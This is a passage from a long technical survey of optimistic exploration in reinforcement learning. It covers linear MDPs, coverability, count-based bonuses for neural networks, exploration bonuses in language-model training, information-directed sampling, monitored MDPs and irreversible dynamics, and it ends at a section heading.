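| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 6.1 | 0.40β |

The agent has never tried a pair of the last kind, but it already has the equivalent of six trials of one. If every pair had its own feature, the bonus for a pair after n trials would be β/√(n + λ), and the agent would again be counting the trials of each pair separately.

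Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of LSVI-UCB over T steps is at most about √(d³H³T), which doesn't depend on the number of states. With d = H = 10 and 100 million steps, the bound is 10 million, or 0.1 per step. For a million unrelated states with four actions each, the best possible worst-case bound would be about 200 million, which is more than the agent could lose.

However, the bound relies heavily on the assumption of linearity. If the true probabilities differ from a linear model by up to ζ, the bound gains a term of ζdHT, which grows in proportion to T. In the same example, an error of 0.001 could add another 0.1 per step, which more data would not remove.

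*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reduced the bound by a factor of √(dH), which is 10 in this example. The new bound matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when the number of episodes is large. The algorithm gives less weight to observations where the next state's value varies a lot. Like UCBVI, it relies on the variance of the true optimal values. It also changes its policy only after it has collected substantially more data.

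### When the computation is too hard

In a linear MDP, both the rewards and the transitions have to fit the features. A much weaker assumption is that only the optimal values fit them. Kane (2022) showed in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* that, under this assumption, a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find one unless NP = RP. If NP did equal RP, there would be fast randomised algorithms for a huge class of problems researchers believe to be hard.

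The proof turns a logic puzzle into an MDP with predictable transitions and a constant number of actions, so an agent that quickly found a good policy would also quickly solve the puzzle. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) strengthened the result in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. They showed that, under a stronger assumption about how hard such puzzles are, the computing time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the episode length.

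Assuming that more policies have linear values doesn't necessarily help. Karimi (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assumes linear values for a whole set of policies and finds that learning is still computationally hard for two common types of policy set. These results apply to every learning method, optimistic or not. An optimistic agent should follow the best plan its data allow, but it may have no practical way to compute that plan.

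### Coverability

Linearity is only one reason why an agent might be able to explore a large environment. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose a more general measure. Let d(s, a) be the probability that an agent following some policy is at a given pair on a given step. Now imagine that someone who knows the environment may choose how often each pair appears in a dataset, and call these frequencies μ(s, a). The coverability coefficient is

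C = the smallest achievable value, over all choices of μ, of the largest ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a),

where the largest ratio is over all policies, pairs and steps. If C is small, one dataset could cover everything that any policy might do. C is never larger than the number of pairs, because equal frequencies already achieve that.

C can be much smaller than the number of state-action pairs. Suppose a video game has 100 underlying situations and four actions. Each situation can appear as any of a million images, and no two situations share an image. If each image counts as a state, there are 100 million states and 400 million state-action pairs. But there are only 400 combinations of situation and action, so a dataset could give each combination a 1/400 share, with images appearing as often as the game produces them in that situation. No policy could then reach a state-action pair more than 400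 times as often as it appears in the data, so C is at most 400.

Xie and colleagues prove that an optimistic algorithm called GOLF can exploit this without knowing μ or the hidden situations. The agent has a set F of candidate value functions. Before each episode, it discards those that fit its data too poorly, picks the remaining one that promises the most reward from the starting state, and follows the greedy policy for it. If an episode's total reward is at most 1, the regret over T episodes is at most about

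H√(C × T × log|F|),

up to logarithmic factors. With a million episodes of ten steps and C = 400, this is 200,000 before the logarithms, or 0.2 per episode. The proof requires F to be rich enough that planning one step back from any candidate gives a function that is also in F.

The dataset has to cover all policies. The condition for a traverse event was weaker, requiring coverage only of the pairs that the best policy uses. A dataset meeting that condition always exists, because the best policy could generate it, so its existence can't show that an environment is easy to explore. Xie and colleagues prove that several weaker kinds of coverage, including this one, are not enough for efficient exploration.

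GOLF is also hard to use in practice because the agent must search its remaining value functions for all steps of the episode at once. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) replaces this search with a more manageable objective that measures how well the agent's policies cover the environment. This gives efficient algorithms under an extra assumption about what the agent can represent. It is still unknown how far that assumption can be weakened.

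### Why neural networks lose their optimism

Practical agents usually estimate values with a neural network. The deep Q-network (DQN), for example, is Q-learning with a network in place of the table. All the network's estimates depend on the same weights, so changing one can also change others, which doesn't happen in a table.

The problem appears even in a model with one weight w and one constant b, which estimates the value of a pair with feature x as wx + b. Suppose the model starts with w = 0 and b = 10, so every pair has an optimistic value of 10. The agent tries the pair at x = 1, gets no reward, and trains the model by gradient descent until its estimate there is 0. Each training step changes w and b by the same amount, so they end at −5 and 5. The untried pair at x = 2 now has a value of −5, lower than that of the pair the agent just tried. The untried pair at x = −1 still has a value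 of 10.

In *Optimistic Exploration Even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in real networks. They started ten networks with high outputs and trained them on a few data points. The networks then gave very different values between and beyond those points, and many of these values were no longer high.

Most networks don't start out optimistic, because the usual starting weights give values near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative. A greedy agent then keeps choosing the first action that gives a reward, as in the earlier example with three actions.

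### Approximate counts

Adding a bonus requires an estimate of how often the agent has tried each action in each state, but in a large environment the agent rarely sees the same state twice. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced pseudo-counts, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar states. The agent trains a model that gives each state a probability based on the states seen so far. It then calculates the pseudo-count from how much a state's probability rises after training the model on that state once more.

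If the model counted exactly, a state seen N times in n steps would have a probability of p = N/n before the extra observation and q = (N + 1)/(n + 1) after it. Solving these two equations for N gives

N = p(1 − q)/(q − p).

If the probability rises from 2% to 3%, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If it rises to only 2.01%, the pseudo-count is about 196, because one more observation hardly changed the model. Other methods count visits to a simplified version of the state, such as a shrunken image of the screen.

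The agent then adds β/√N to its reward, much as MBIE-EB does. Rashid and colleagues point out that this only raises the estimates of pairs the agent has already tried. For an untried pair, the estimate is whatever the network predicts. If that prediction is close to zero, the bonus at first discourages exploration, because it raises the value of the action the agent has tried and leaves the others low.

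### Keeping the optimism outside the network

Their solution, OPIQ, adds the optimism after the network has made its estimate:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M.

The constant C here, which is unrelated to coverability, sets the size of the optimism, and M sets how fast it fades. With C = 10 and M = 2, an untried pair gets an extra 10, which falls to 2.5 after one trial and 0.1 after nine. Training can't erase this term because it depends only on the counts.

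The agent uses Q⁺ in two places. When it chooses an action, the extra term makes it try new actions in its current state. When it computes a Q-learning target, the term raises the value of earlier steps that lead to states with untried actions. OPIQ also keeps the usual β/√N bonus on rewards. For problems small enough for a table, Rashid and colleagues prove that OPIQ with M of at least 1 has the same regret rate as the optimistic Q-learning algorithm from 2018, even though all its estimates start at zero.

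OPIQ was tested on three problems with rare rewards. On a chain of 100 states, a DQN with only the reward bonus couldn't reliably find the goal. Raising its starting outputs helped a lot, but OPIQ still did better. In a maze that the agent saw as an image, none of the rival methods found the goal, including the DQN with higher starting outputs.

They also tested a version of OPIQ that used Q⁺ only to choose actions. This was its only difference from the DQN with a reward bonus, yet it found the goal in the maze. This is good evidence that the DQN failed because it lacked optimism about untried actions.

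The third problem was the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must complete long sequences of actions before scoring. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms, significantly more than the other methods. Each method had only four runs, each with a quarter of the usual training time, so the result doesn't show which would do best after full training.

*Montezuma's Revenge* was for years the main test of exploration bonuses, and it made them look better than they were. In 2020, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues added several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and compared them across Atari games. The bonuses raised scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* but offered little improvement over epsilon-greedy exploration on most other games, and they often did worse than epsilon-greedy where exploration was easy.

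Later agents did not rely on one fixed bonus. In 2020, Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues presented Agent57, the first agent to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It learns several policies with bonuses of different sizes and uses an upper-confidence-bound bandit algorithm to choose among them. Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, instead stores promising states, returns to them and explores from there.

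### Rewarding rare answers from language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. We can treat either each token or the whole answer as an action. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible answers of 100 tokens, so counting how often each whole answer has been tried is useless.

In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to each question and a program checks whether each one is correct. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group is wrong, the model learns nothing from the rewards. The model explores only through randomness in its output, which shrinks as training makes successful answers more likely.

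*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) measured this loss of variety by comparing all the answers a model gave during training with the same number from the original, untrained model. The model in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer than the original. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions had given it no reward to learn from, so its tendency to repeat one answer had carried over from the questions it had solved.

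Their remedy counts only final answers. A model can reach the answer 42 by countless chains of reasoning, but on average they found fewer than 50 different final answers per question. If the model has given answer a to question x a total of N times, the bonus is

min(1, √(1/N)),

multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2 depending on the model. It falls to half its maximum after four appearances and a tenth after 100. The update applies only to the reasoning that leads to the answer. Otherwise the model could collect the bonus by attaching an odd answer to the same reasoning.

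The bonus helped the models solve more training questions, but it did not consistently help on new ones. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the bonus keeps rewarding the model for repeating wrong answers. Retrying a slot machine that failed once is informative because it may pay next time, but a wrong answer to a mathematics question is always wrong.

They therefore tried two changes. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus, so that answers the model has given often receive a penalty. With a constant of 0.5, the penalty starts after four appearances. The second penalises answers that occur more than once in the same group, regardless of how often the model gave them in the past.

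The table shows results on competition mathematics for two models, each trained on an easier set of questions (MATH) and a harder one (DAPO). The first figure is the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly in one attempt, at its best point in training. The second is the percentage it answers correctly at least once in 32 attempts, at the end of training.

| Training method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
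|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 23.1, 39.5 | 21.8, 36.2 | 38.5, 59.3 | 40.3, 58.0 |
| Plain bonus | 23.6, 42.5 | 21.4, 38.8 | 37.9, 58.2 | 39.7, 58.0 |
| Bonus minus a constant | 24.2, 41.7 | 24.3, 39.3 | 39.5, 57.8 | 41.9, 58.9 |
| Penalty for repeats in the group | 24.1, 42.6 | 22.9, 41.0 | 39.0, 61.0 | 41.3, 59.4 |

The plain bonus lowered single-answer accuracy in three of the four cases. Subtracting a constant raised it by 1.0 to 2.5 points in all four. At the end of training, the penalty for repeats gave the best results with 32 answers. These results are averages of three runs, and some differences are within the spread between runs.

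The same paper also tested 996 questions that the original Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. Exploration helped even more in solving these during training, but none of the methods, with or without a bonus, meaningfully improved performance on the test questions.

Counting outcomes works only if the model can generalise. Song and colleagues prove this in a bandit problem with K actions, which stand for chains of reasoning, and a much smaller number m of outcomes. If only one action leads to the best outcome and trying the others doesn't help find it, the agent must try a large share of the K actions. If seeing an outcome once reveals every action that leads to it, the regret over T rounds is only about √(mT), up to a logarithmic factor. A real language model is probably somewhere between these extremes.

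### Measuring novelty with the model's own features

Many tasks have no short final answer to count. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the linear bonus instead. As the features h of an answer, they take the model's internal activations, averaged over all the tokens and reduced to 512 numbers. The novelty of an answer is

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h,

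where Σ plays the same role as Λ in a linear MDP. This is the square of the linear bonus without its constant β. Two answers with different wording but similar activations count as nearly the same.

Tuyls and colleagues first tested this without any training. The model wrote a large pool of answers, and the algorithm picked a varied set to check by repeatedly choosing the most novel one. With a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, this improved the efficiency of checking by more than 50% on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The method is useful when checking answers takes more resources than writing them, but it doesn't save computing time because the model still has to write the whole pool.

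They then added the novelty score to the reward in GRPO. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a smaller Qwen model trained this way needed 80 attempts per problem to match what the same model trained with ordinary GRPO achieved in 256. With many attempts per problem, the model trained with ordinary GRPO also did worse than the original model, and the novelty bonus removed this loss.

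In this training method, Σ includes only the answers in the current group. The bonus therefore rewards answers that differ from one another, even if the model has given each of them many times before. An upper confidence bound would shrink as the model repeated those answers.

### Optimism when learning from preferences

For many tasks, no program can check the answers, so people compare pairs of them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to earn high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually the version they started with. If the reference model almost never gives the best kind of answer, people don't get to compare that kind with others.

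Three methods from 2024, known as XPO, SELM and VPO, try to solve this with optimism. The theory behind SELM and VPO resembles acting on the most favourable plausible model. They choose the reward model r that minimises

misfit to the comparisons − κ × the best score any policy could get under r,

where κ sets the amount of optimism. A policy's score is its average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model, which measures how far it has moved.

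Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that this bonus isn't optimistic. They prove that under the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, fitting the reward model with or without the bonus leads to the same set of policies. To see why, consider adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a question. The best possible score rises by 5, which increases the bonus, but the reward model fits the comparisons equally well and the best policy doesn't change.

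Some other measures of divergence are worse. With the reversed Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, the bonus is highest when the new policy is identical to the reference model, so it discourages the exploration it was meant to encourage.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the three methods have worked in practice, and explain that the methods' implementations use approximations that change the bonus. Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) covers these approximations as special cases. The simplest version samples answers from the reference model and lowers the probability of giving them again, which leaves more probability for rarer answers. They apply it only to answers that lost a comparison, so that it doesn't suppress good ones.

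The table shows how often each trained model beat its original version on held-out questions, according to a separate reward model. All the methods use the usual divergence.

| Method | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Original bonus without approximations | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

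The original bonus makes no difference, as expected from the proof. GEB's lead over the best earlier method is only about one point, and the answers hardly became more varied, with the proportion of distinct four-word sequences rising from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

GEB helped more when good answers were rare. Li and colleagues trained another model on 12,000 mathematics questions, after removing those it could already solve within two attempts. They gave the trained model 16 attempts at each test question. GEB raised the share it solved from 58% to 65–66% on OlympiadBench, and from 23% to 28–29% on the 2025 AIME. However, the three versions of GEB needed values of κ ranging from 0.000005 to 50, so anyone using a new version would have to tune κ carefully.

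Their definition of optimism also differs from the one used for bandits. It requires the bonus to favour answers more strongly if earlier policies rarely gave them, but in practice they use the reference model in place of those policies. The reference model may rarely give an answer because it is nonsense, and that answer still counts as unexplored after the model being trained has tried it many times.

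Two of the same authors, Li and Li (2026), later proposed a method without a bonus. *LAD* trains the model to spread its probability over good answers in proportion to how good they are. In a bandit problem with 50 actions and three separate groups of good ones, GRPO put nearly all its probability on one action, while LAD kept some on all three groups. On six sets of mathematics problems, LAD's average score was 40.1%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO and 38.5% for the best of the other methods. LAD preserves variety among the answers the model already gives, but it doesn't direct the model towards answers it hasn't tried.

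### How language models explore on their own

Language models also choose what to try without special training, for example when they plan experiments. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on seven datasets of completed experiments. In one task, a model chose 50 of 1,728 possible reaction conditions over ten rounds and saw the results after each one. The researchers compared the models with other methods, including upper confidence bounds and posterior sampling.

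The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, the text they write before making a choice. Yet they picked less uncertain candidates than any of the statistical methods that predict results did, including a purely greedy one. Their picks were also closer to past experiments than those of any other method except directed evolution, which changes one component of the best candidate so far.

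A separate language model scored how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore. This score did not correlate with how rare the chosen candidates were or how far they lay from past ones, and it correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. Explicitly instructing the models to explore made no difference. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models lack the ability to find uncertain candidates, rather than the inclination to try them.

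The researchers trace the problem to the list of past results in the prompt, which seems to anchor the models' choices. A statistical tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. When they also removed the list, so that past data reached the models only through the tool, the models explored about as much as posterior sampling does.

However, more exploration did not clearly improve results. Removing the list helped on some datasets and hurt on others, and seven datasets were too few to establish an overall effect. The models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, but no configuration decisively beat the average statistical method across all seven. Akke and colleagues suggest that staying close to past successes may help when good candidates resemble one another.

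## When does optimism fail to gather the information it needs?

An optimistic agent gains either reward or information from its choices, but it only looks for information about actions that might still be the best. Once it knows that an action is inferior, it stops taking that action, even if taking it would show which of the others is best.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) contains a simple example. One of K actions, number θ, always gives a reward of 1, and the rest give 0. An extra action gives a reward of 1/(2θ), which reveals θ. The agent knows all this except the value of θ.

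The extra action never gives a reward above 0.5, so it can't be the best. An optimistic agent therefore ignores it and tries the others one at a time. With 100 other actions, it makes 49.5 wrong choices and loses 49.5 units of reward on average. An agent that starts with the extra action loses less than 1 unit and then knows which action is best. Posterior sampling fails in the same way, because it takes only actions that have some chance of being the best.

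### When the agent can't see its reward

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right end. The agent starts one step from the small coin. It sees a coin's reward only if it has first pressed a button, and pressing the button reduces its total reward. The coins give the same reward whether or not the agent has pressed the button, so the best policy is to walk to the large coin without pressing it.

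Suppose the corridor has ten cells, the coins give rewards of 0.1 and 1, pressing the button subtracts 0.2, and γ = 0.99. An optimistic agent initially values both coins at 1. The table does not account for the time it takes to press the button.

| Plan | Value the agent expects | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Small coin, no button | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Large coin, no button | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Button, then small coin | 0.79 | −0.10 |
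| Button, then large coin | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The agent chooses the first plan. Because it doesn't see the reward of 0.1, its estimate stays at 1, and it makes the same choice in every later episode. Predicting the missing reward doesn't help, because the agent can't predict rewards accurately until it has seen some.

More frequent rewards don't necessarily help either. Parisi and colleagues consider a version where every empty cell gives a visible penalty that grows with its distance from the large coin. The agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties sooner.

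The corridor is a monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, which combines an ordinary environment with a monitor. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, and it determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward. It could be a device with a limited battery or a human expert who is sometimes away. The agent's goal is to maximise the total of both kinds of reward, including any it can't see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) contrasts Mon-MDPs with the better-known partially observable MDPs, where the agent can't fully see the state.

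The corresponding framework for bandit problems is partial monitoring, in which the agent may not see the reward even for the action it takes and has to learn from other signals. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, call partial monitoring a well-known example of optimism failing.

### Seeking out the least-visited pair

Parisi and colleagues address this problem by separating exploration from the agent's reward estimates. On each step t, the agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often and divides ln t by the number of times it has tried that pair. If the result is above a threshold, the agent heads for that pair. Otherwise, it makes the greedy choice. Their experiments used a threshold of 0.01, so at step 40,000 the agent explores unless it has tried every pair at least 1,060 times.

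In a Mon-MDP, the state includes the state of the monitor, so taking a coin with the monitor on and taking it with the monitor off are different state-action pairs. The agent has to press the button to try both. To find its way to each pair, it learns a separate set of values with an imaginary reward of 1 for reaching that pair. It can always see this reward, even when the monitor hides the real one.

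The method converges to the optimal policy if there is a limit, D, on the average number of steps the agent needs to reach any state-action pair from any state. This rules out environments where a mistake can trap the agent. Every environment reward must also be visible in at least one monitor state, and the monitor must never show a false reward.

The proof shows that the agent tries every pair infinitely often and that the share of its steps spent exploring shrinks to zero, but this share can shrink slowly. With 40 pairs, D = 10 and a threshold of 0.01, the bound still allows the agent to explore on 55% of its first million steps.

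Parisi and colleagues tested the method in eight small environments, both with fully visible rewards and with five kinds of monitor. They ran each combination 100 times, and only this method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all the environments and monitors. Randomly hiding non-zero rewards half the time was enough to mislead a purely optimistic agent.

However, these tests measured the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring. The ratio never fell below the threshold during training, so the agent kept exploring on every step, even after its greedy policy had become optimal. The results therefore don't show that the method loses little reward while it learns.

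### Optimism about seeing the reward

Visiting all pairs equally often is wasteful, and some rewards may never be visible. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by extending MBIE-EB, the optimistic algorithm that adds a bonus of β/√n. The extended version uses separate bonuses for the environment's rewards, the monitor's rewards and the transitions. The bonus for an environment reward shrinks only when the agent sees that reward.

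If a reward is never visible, its bonus never shrinks, and the agent would keep returning for it. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore make the agent assume that any reward it has never seen is the lowest possible. But this pessimism alone would also make the agent avoid rewards that are merely hard to see.

To prevent this, the agent spends some episodes only on trying to see new rewards. In these episodes, it is optimistic about its chance of seeing them. After n failed attempts, it puts that chance at

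1 − e^(−c/n),

where c sets how cautious the agent is about giving up. With c = 5, the estimate is 39% after ten failures and 5% after 100.

The agent aims for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward were as low as possible. If one of those rewards is actually large, the agent will miss it, but no amount of exploration could have revealed it.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first upper limit on the number of mistakes an agent makes in Mon-MDPs. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the agent sees a reward on only 5% of its attempts instead of all of them, the limit is 20 times as high. They also show for a simpler bandit problem that this dependence is essentially unavoidable.

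The new method did significantly better than the earlier one in 43 of the same 48 combinations of environment and monitor, and about as well in the other five. However, Kazemipour and colleagues tuned its parameters by hand for each environment. In one test, telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the number of steps it needed by 30% on average. But both methods count visits, and in large Mon-MDPs the agent can't visit every pair often enough.

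### A linear bandit where optimism is far from the best

Optimism can also miss useful information even when the agent sees every reward it receives. Lattimore and Szepesvári study linear bandits, where average rewards are weighted sums of known features, as in a linear MDP, so each trial also gives the agent information about other actions.

One version of the example has three actions. The true weights, which the agent doesn't know, are 1 and 0. Each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

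| Action | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 |
| C | (0.99, 0.02) | 0.99 |

The agent takes A so often that it soon knows the first weight accurately. It still has to find out whether C is better than A. If the second weight is w, C is better when 0.99 + 0.02w is more than 1, which means w is more than 0.5.

Action B measures w directly. By the reasoning behind the Lai–Robbins bound, the agent needs about 2 ln T / 0.5² = 8 ln T trials of B to rule out a value of 0.5. Each trial loses 1 unit, so the total loss is about 8 ln T.

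Action C is a much worse test because changing w from 0 to 0.5 raises its reward by only 0.01. The agent would need 2 ln T / 0.01² = 20,000 ln T trials, each losing 0.01, for a total loss of 200 ln T.

An optimistic agent stops taking B once it is confident that w is below 1, because B then can't be better than A. With a bonus of √(2 ln T / n), this takes about 2 ln T trials, a quarter of the number needed to rule out C. The agent has to get the rest of its evidence from C, which adds about 150 ln T to its regret.

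| Source of evidence about w | Trials of B | Trials of C | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 8 ln T | none | 8 ln T |
| An optimistic agent's choices | 2 ln T | 15,000 ln T | 152 ln T |
| C only | none | 20,000 ln T | 200 ln T |

If C is even closer to A, with features (0.999, 0.002), the best possible regret is still 8 ln T, but the optimistic agent's rises to about 1,500 ln T. A wider bonus would make the agent try B more often, but Lattimore and Szepesvári show that for any fixed multiple of the usual bonus, there is a version of C for which the agent still doesn't try B enough. As T grows, an optimistic agent's regret can therefore be arbitrarily many times the best achievable. The same is true of posterior sampling, because its draws soon hardly ever make B look best.

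Lattimore and Szepesvári also give an algorithm that reaches the best rate. It roughly estimates the gaps, calculates how often to try each action and follows that plan. If later data don't fit the estimates, it switches to UCB. They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive" and leave designing a practical one to future work.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, weighs what an action costs against what it reveals. On each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of taking each action so as to minimise

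(expected loss on this step)² / expected information about which action is best.

In the example with 100 ordinary actions and one revealing action, the revealing action has an expected loss of 0.97 and gives 6.6 bits of information, for a ratio of 0.14. An ordinary action has an expected loss of 0.99 and gives 0.08 bits, for a ratio of about 12. The agent takes the revealing action first because its ratio is lower.

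Information-directed sampling can also combine tests. Suppose only one of 1,024 features is good. The agent may choose any set of k features, and it receives a reward of 1/k if the set contains the good one. Choosing the good feature alone gives the highest reward, so an optimistic agent tests features one at a time and may fail 1,023 times. Information-directed sampling tests half of the remaining features on each step and finds the good one in ten steps. Its first test has the same expected reward as testing a single feature, 1/1,024.

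The formula counts only information about which action is best. A shop that can display all its products at once doesn't need to know a customer's second favourite, but an agent that valued all information equally might hide her favourite to learn which product she likes second best.

The agent sometimes has to choose at random. Suppose one action is known to give a reward half the time, while another gives a reward either a quarter or three quarters of the time, and the agent doesn't know which. If the agent always made the same choice when it had the same beliefs, it could choose the known action, learn nothing that would change its beliefs, and so choose that action forever.

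The main drawback is that it can be hard to calculate how much information an action will give. Parisi and colleagues note that methods of this kind could press a button that reveals rewards despite a penalty for pressing it, but that the calculations can be intractable even in small problems.

Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, developed an efficient version of information-directed sampling for linear bandits that doesn't need prior beliefs. Its regret grows at the best possible logarithmic rate, and its worst-case bound matches the best known one for LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm. On the three-action example with less noise, it reached the best rate of growth after about 100,000 steps and did significantly better than LinUCB over a million. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*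 (2024) reports that LinUCB and posterior sampling also did much worse on this example than its own methods, one of which performed comparably to information-directed sampling.

### Changing rewards and noisy rewards

How much an agent should explore also depends on why it is uncertain. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (Piray, 2026) studies bandit problems where the average rewards drift over time. The agent is less certain when there is more volatility (the variance of the drift on each step) or more noise variance (the variance of the noise in each observed reward). But Piray proves that the best exploration bonus never falls as volatility rises and never rises as noise variance rises.

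Suppose the agent's uncertainty about each of two actions has a variance of 10, and the noise in their rewards has a variance of 1 for the first action and 90 for the second. One trial of each reduces the agent's uncertainty to 10 × 1/(10 + 1) ≈ 0.9 for the first, but only to 10 × 90/(10 + 90) = 9 for the second. A bonus based only on the agent's uncertainty is the same for both actions before these trials. Afterwards it is larger for the noisy action, although further trials of that action will also reveal little.

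Drift has the opposite effect, because it makes old knowledge unreliable and new trials more useful. If the agent ignores an action for n steps, the variance of its belief about that action's value grows by nv. A bonus proportional to the standard deviation then grows roughly as √n, like the bonus in Sutton's Dyna systems.

Piray defines the best bonus by letting the agent choose between continuing with an action and retiring on a fixed salary. The bonus is the amount by which the salary must exceed the action's expected reward to make retirement equally attractive. Noise can't raise the bonus, because an agent with clear observations could add noise to them and do anything an agent with noisy ones can. Drift can raise it, because the agent can keep an action that improves and abandon one that gets worse.

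This is compatible with the Lai–Robbins bound, which requires more trials of noisier actions, because that bound applies when all rewards count equally and the run grows without limit. In that setting, even slow learning eventually makes up for the rewards lost while exploring. Piray instead discounts future rewards, so information that takes too long to gather may not be worth those losses.

Piray also derived a formula for a bonus with these properties, called CAUSE. The table shows the average discounted regret over 200 steps in 1,000 simulations with four actions. The Whittle index is an older method for problems where actions change even when the agent doesn't take them, and it has to be computed numerically.

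| Method | Drift and noise both differ between actions | Only noise differs | Only drift differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 59 | 85 | 323 |
| Posterior sampling | 57 | 105 | 142 |
| Upper confidence bound | 47 | 100 | 139 |
| Information-directed sampling | 43 | 87 | 115 |
| Whittle index | 39 | 75 | 107 |
| CAUSE | 39 | 74 | 103 |

When only the noise differed, upper confidence bounds did worse than greedy choice, which makes no effort to explore. They had less than half the regret of greedy choice when only the drift differed.

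CAUSE needed the amounts of drift and noise as inputs in these tests, and its formula assumes that both follow normal distributions. In another experiment, the agents estimated these amounts themselves. An agent that mistook noise for drift explored the noisy actions 2.6 times as often as one that could distinguish noise from drift.

### Where the optimistic guarantees still hold

None of these examples contradicts the earlier proofs. The proof for R-MAX limits the number of visits to unknown pairs by assuming that the agent sees its rewards, so every visit adds to its data. That assumption fails in the corridor, where the agent can collect the small coin a million times without learning its value. When Parisi and colleagues made all rewards visible in deterministic environments, the purely optimistic agent did best.

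UCB and KL-UCB come close to the Lai–Robbins bound when the actions are unrelated. An agent then has no reason to retake an action it has ruled out, because doing so would reveal nothing about the others. In the revealing-action and linear bandit problems, the actions are related. UCB1's bound still holds in both but is no longer close to the best possible. Piray's problems instead drop the assumption that average rewards stay fixed.

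Optimism is also close to optimal for linear bandits under the worst-case criterion. LinUCB's worst-case regret with d features grows roughly as d√T, and when there are very many actions, no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The three-action example is consistent with that rate. As with UCB1, a smaller gap leads to more mistakes, but each mistake loses less reward. Over a million steps, an optimistic agent therefore loses at most about 4,600 by taking C, whatever the gap.

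Problems like this one may also be uncommon. Kirschner and colleagues found that LinUCB did about as well as information-directed sampling on 100 randomly generated problems with six actions and two features.

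## What if trying an action can do permanent harm?

A self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The regret guarantees for optimistic agents assume that the agent can recover from any error, so a bad trial can only lose reward for a while.

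### Where the guarantees assume recovery

The assumption that the learner can recover from any mistake takes two main forms. In episodic problems, resets limit the damage from a mistake to one episode. UCRL2 learns without resets, and its guarantee instead assumes that the diameter D is finite. The regret bound that Jaksch and colleagues proved for it is proportional to D, so a single state with no way out makes both D and the bound infinite.

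Optimism can fail when the diameter is infinite, even if nothing is dangerous. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) considers the case where a designer lists states that the agent can never reach. UCRL2 assigns these states the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of steps.

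Their own algorithm, TUCRL, ignores possible moves from a state-action pair to unvisited states once it has tried the pair more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t. With 40 pairs, that is about 158 trials at step one million. Regret then grows at a rate of √T again. But Fruit and colleagues still assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach, which rules out traps.

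Sample complexity doesn't require this assumption because it measures mistakes relative to the best the agent can do from its current state. Once the agent is in a trap where every action is equally bad, it makes no further mistakes by this measure.

### Heaven or Hell

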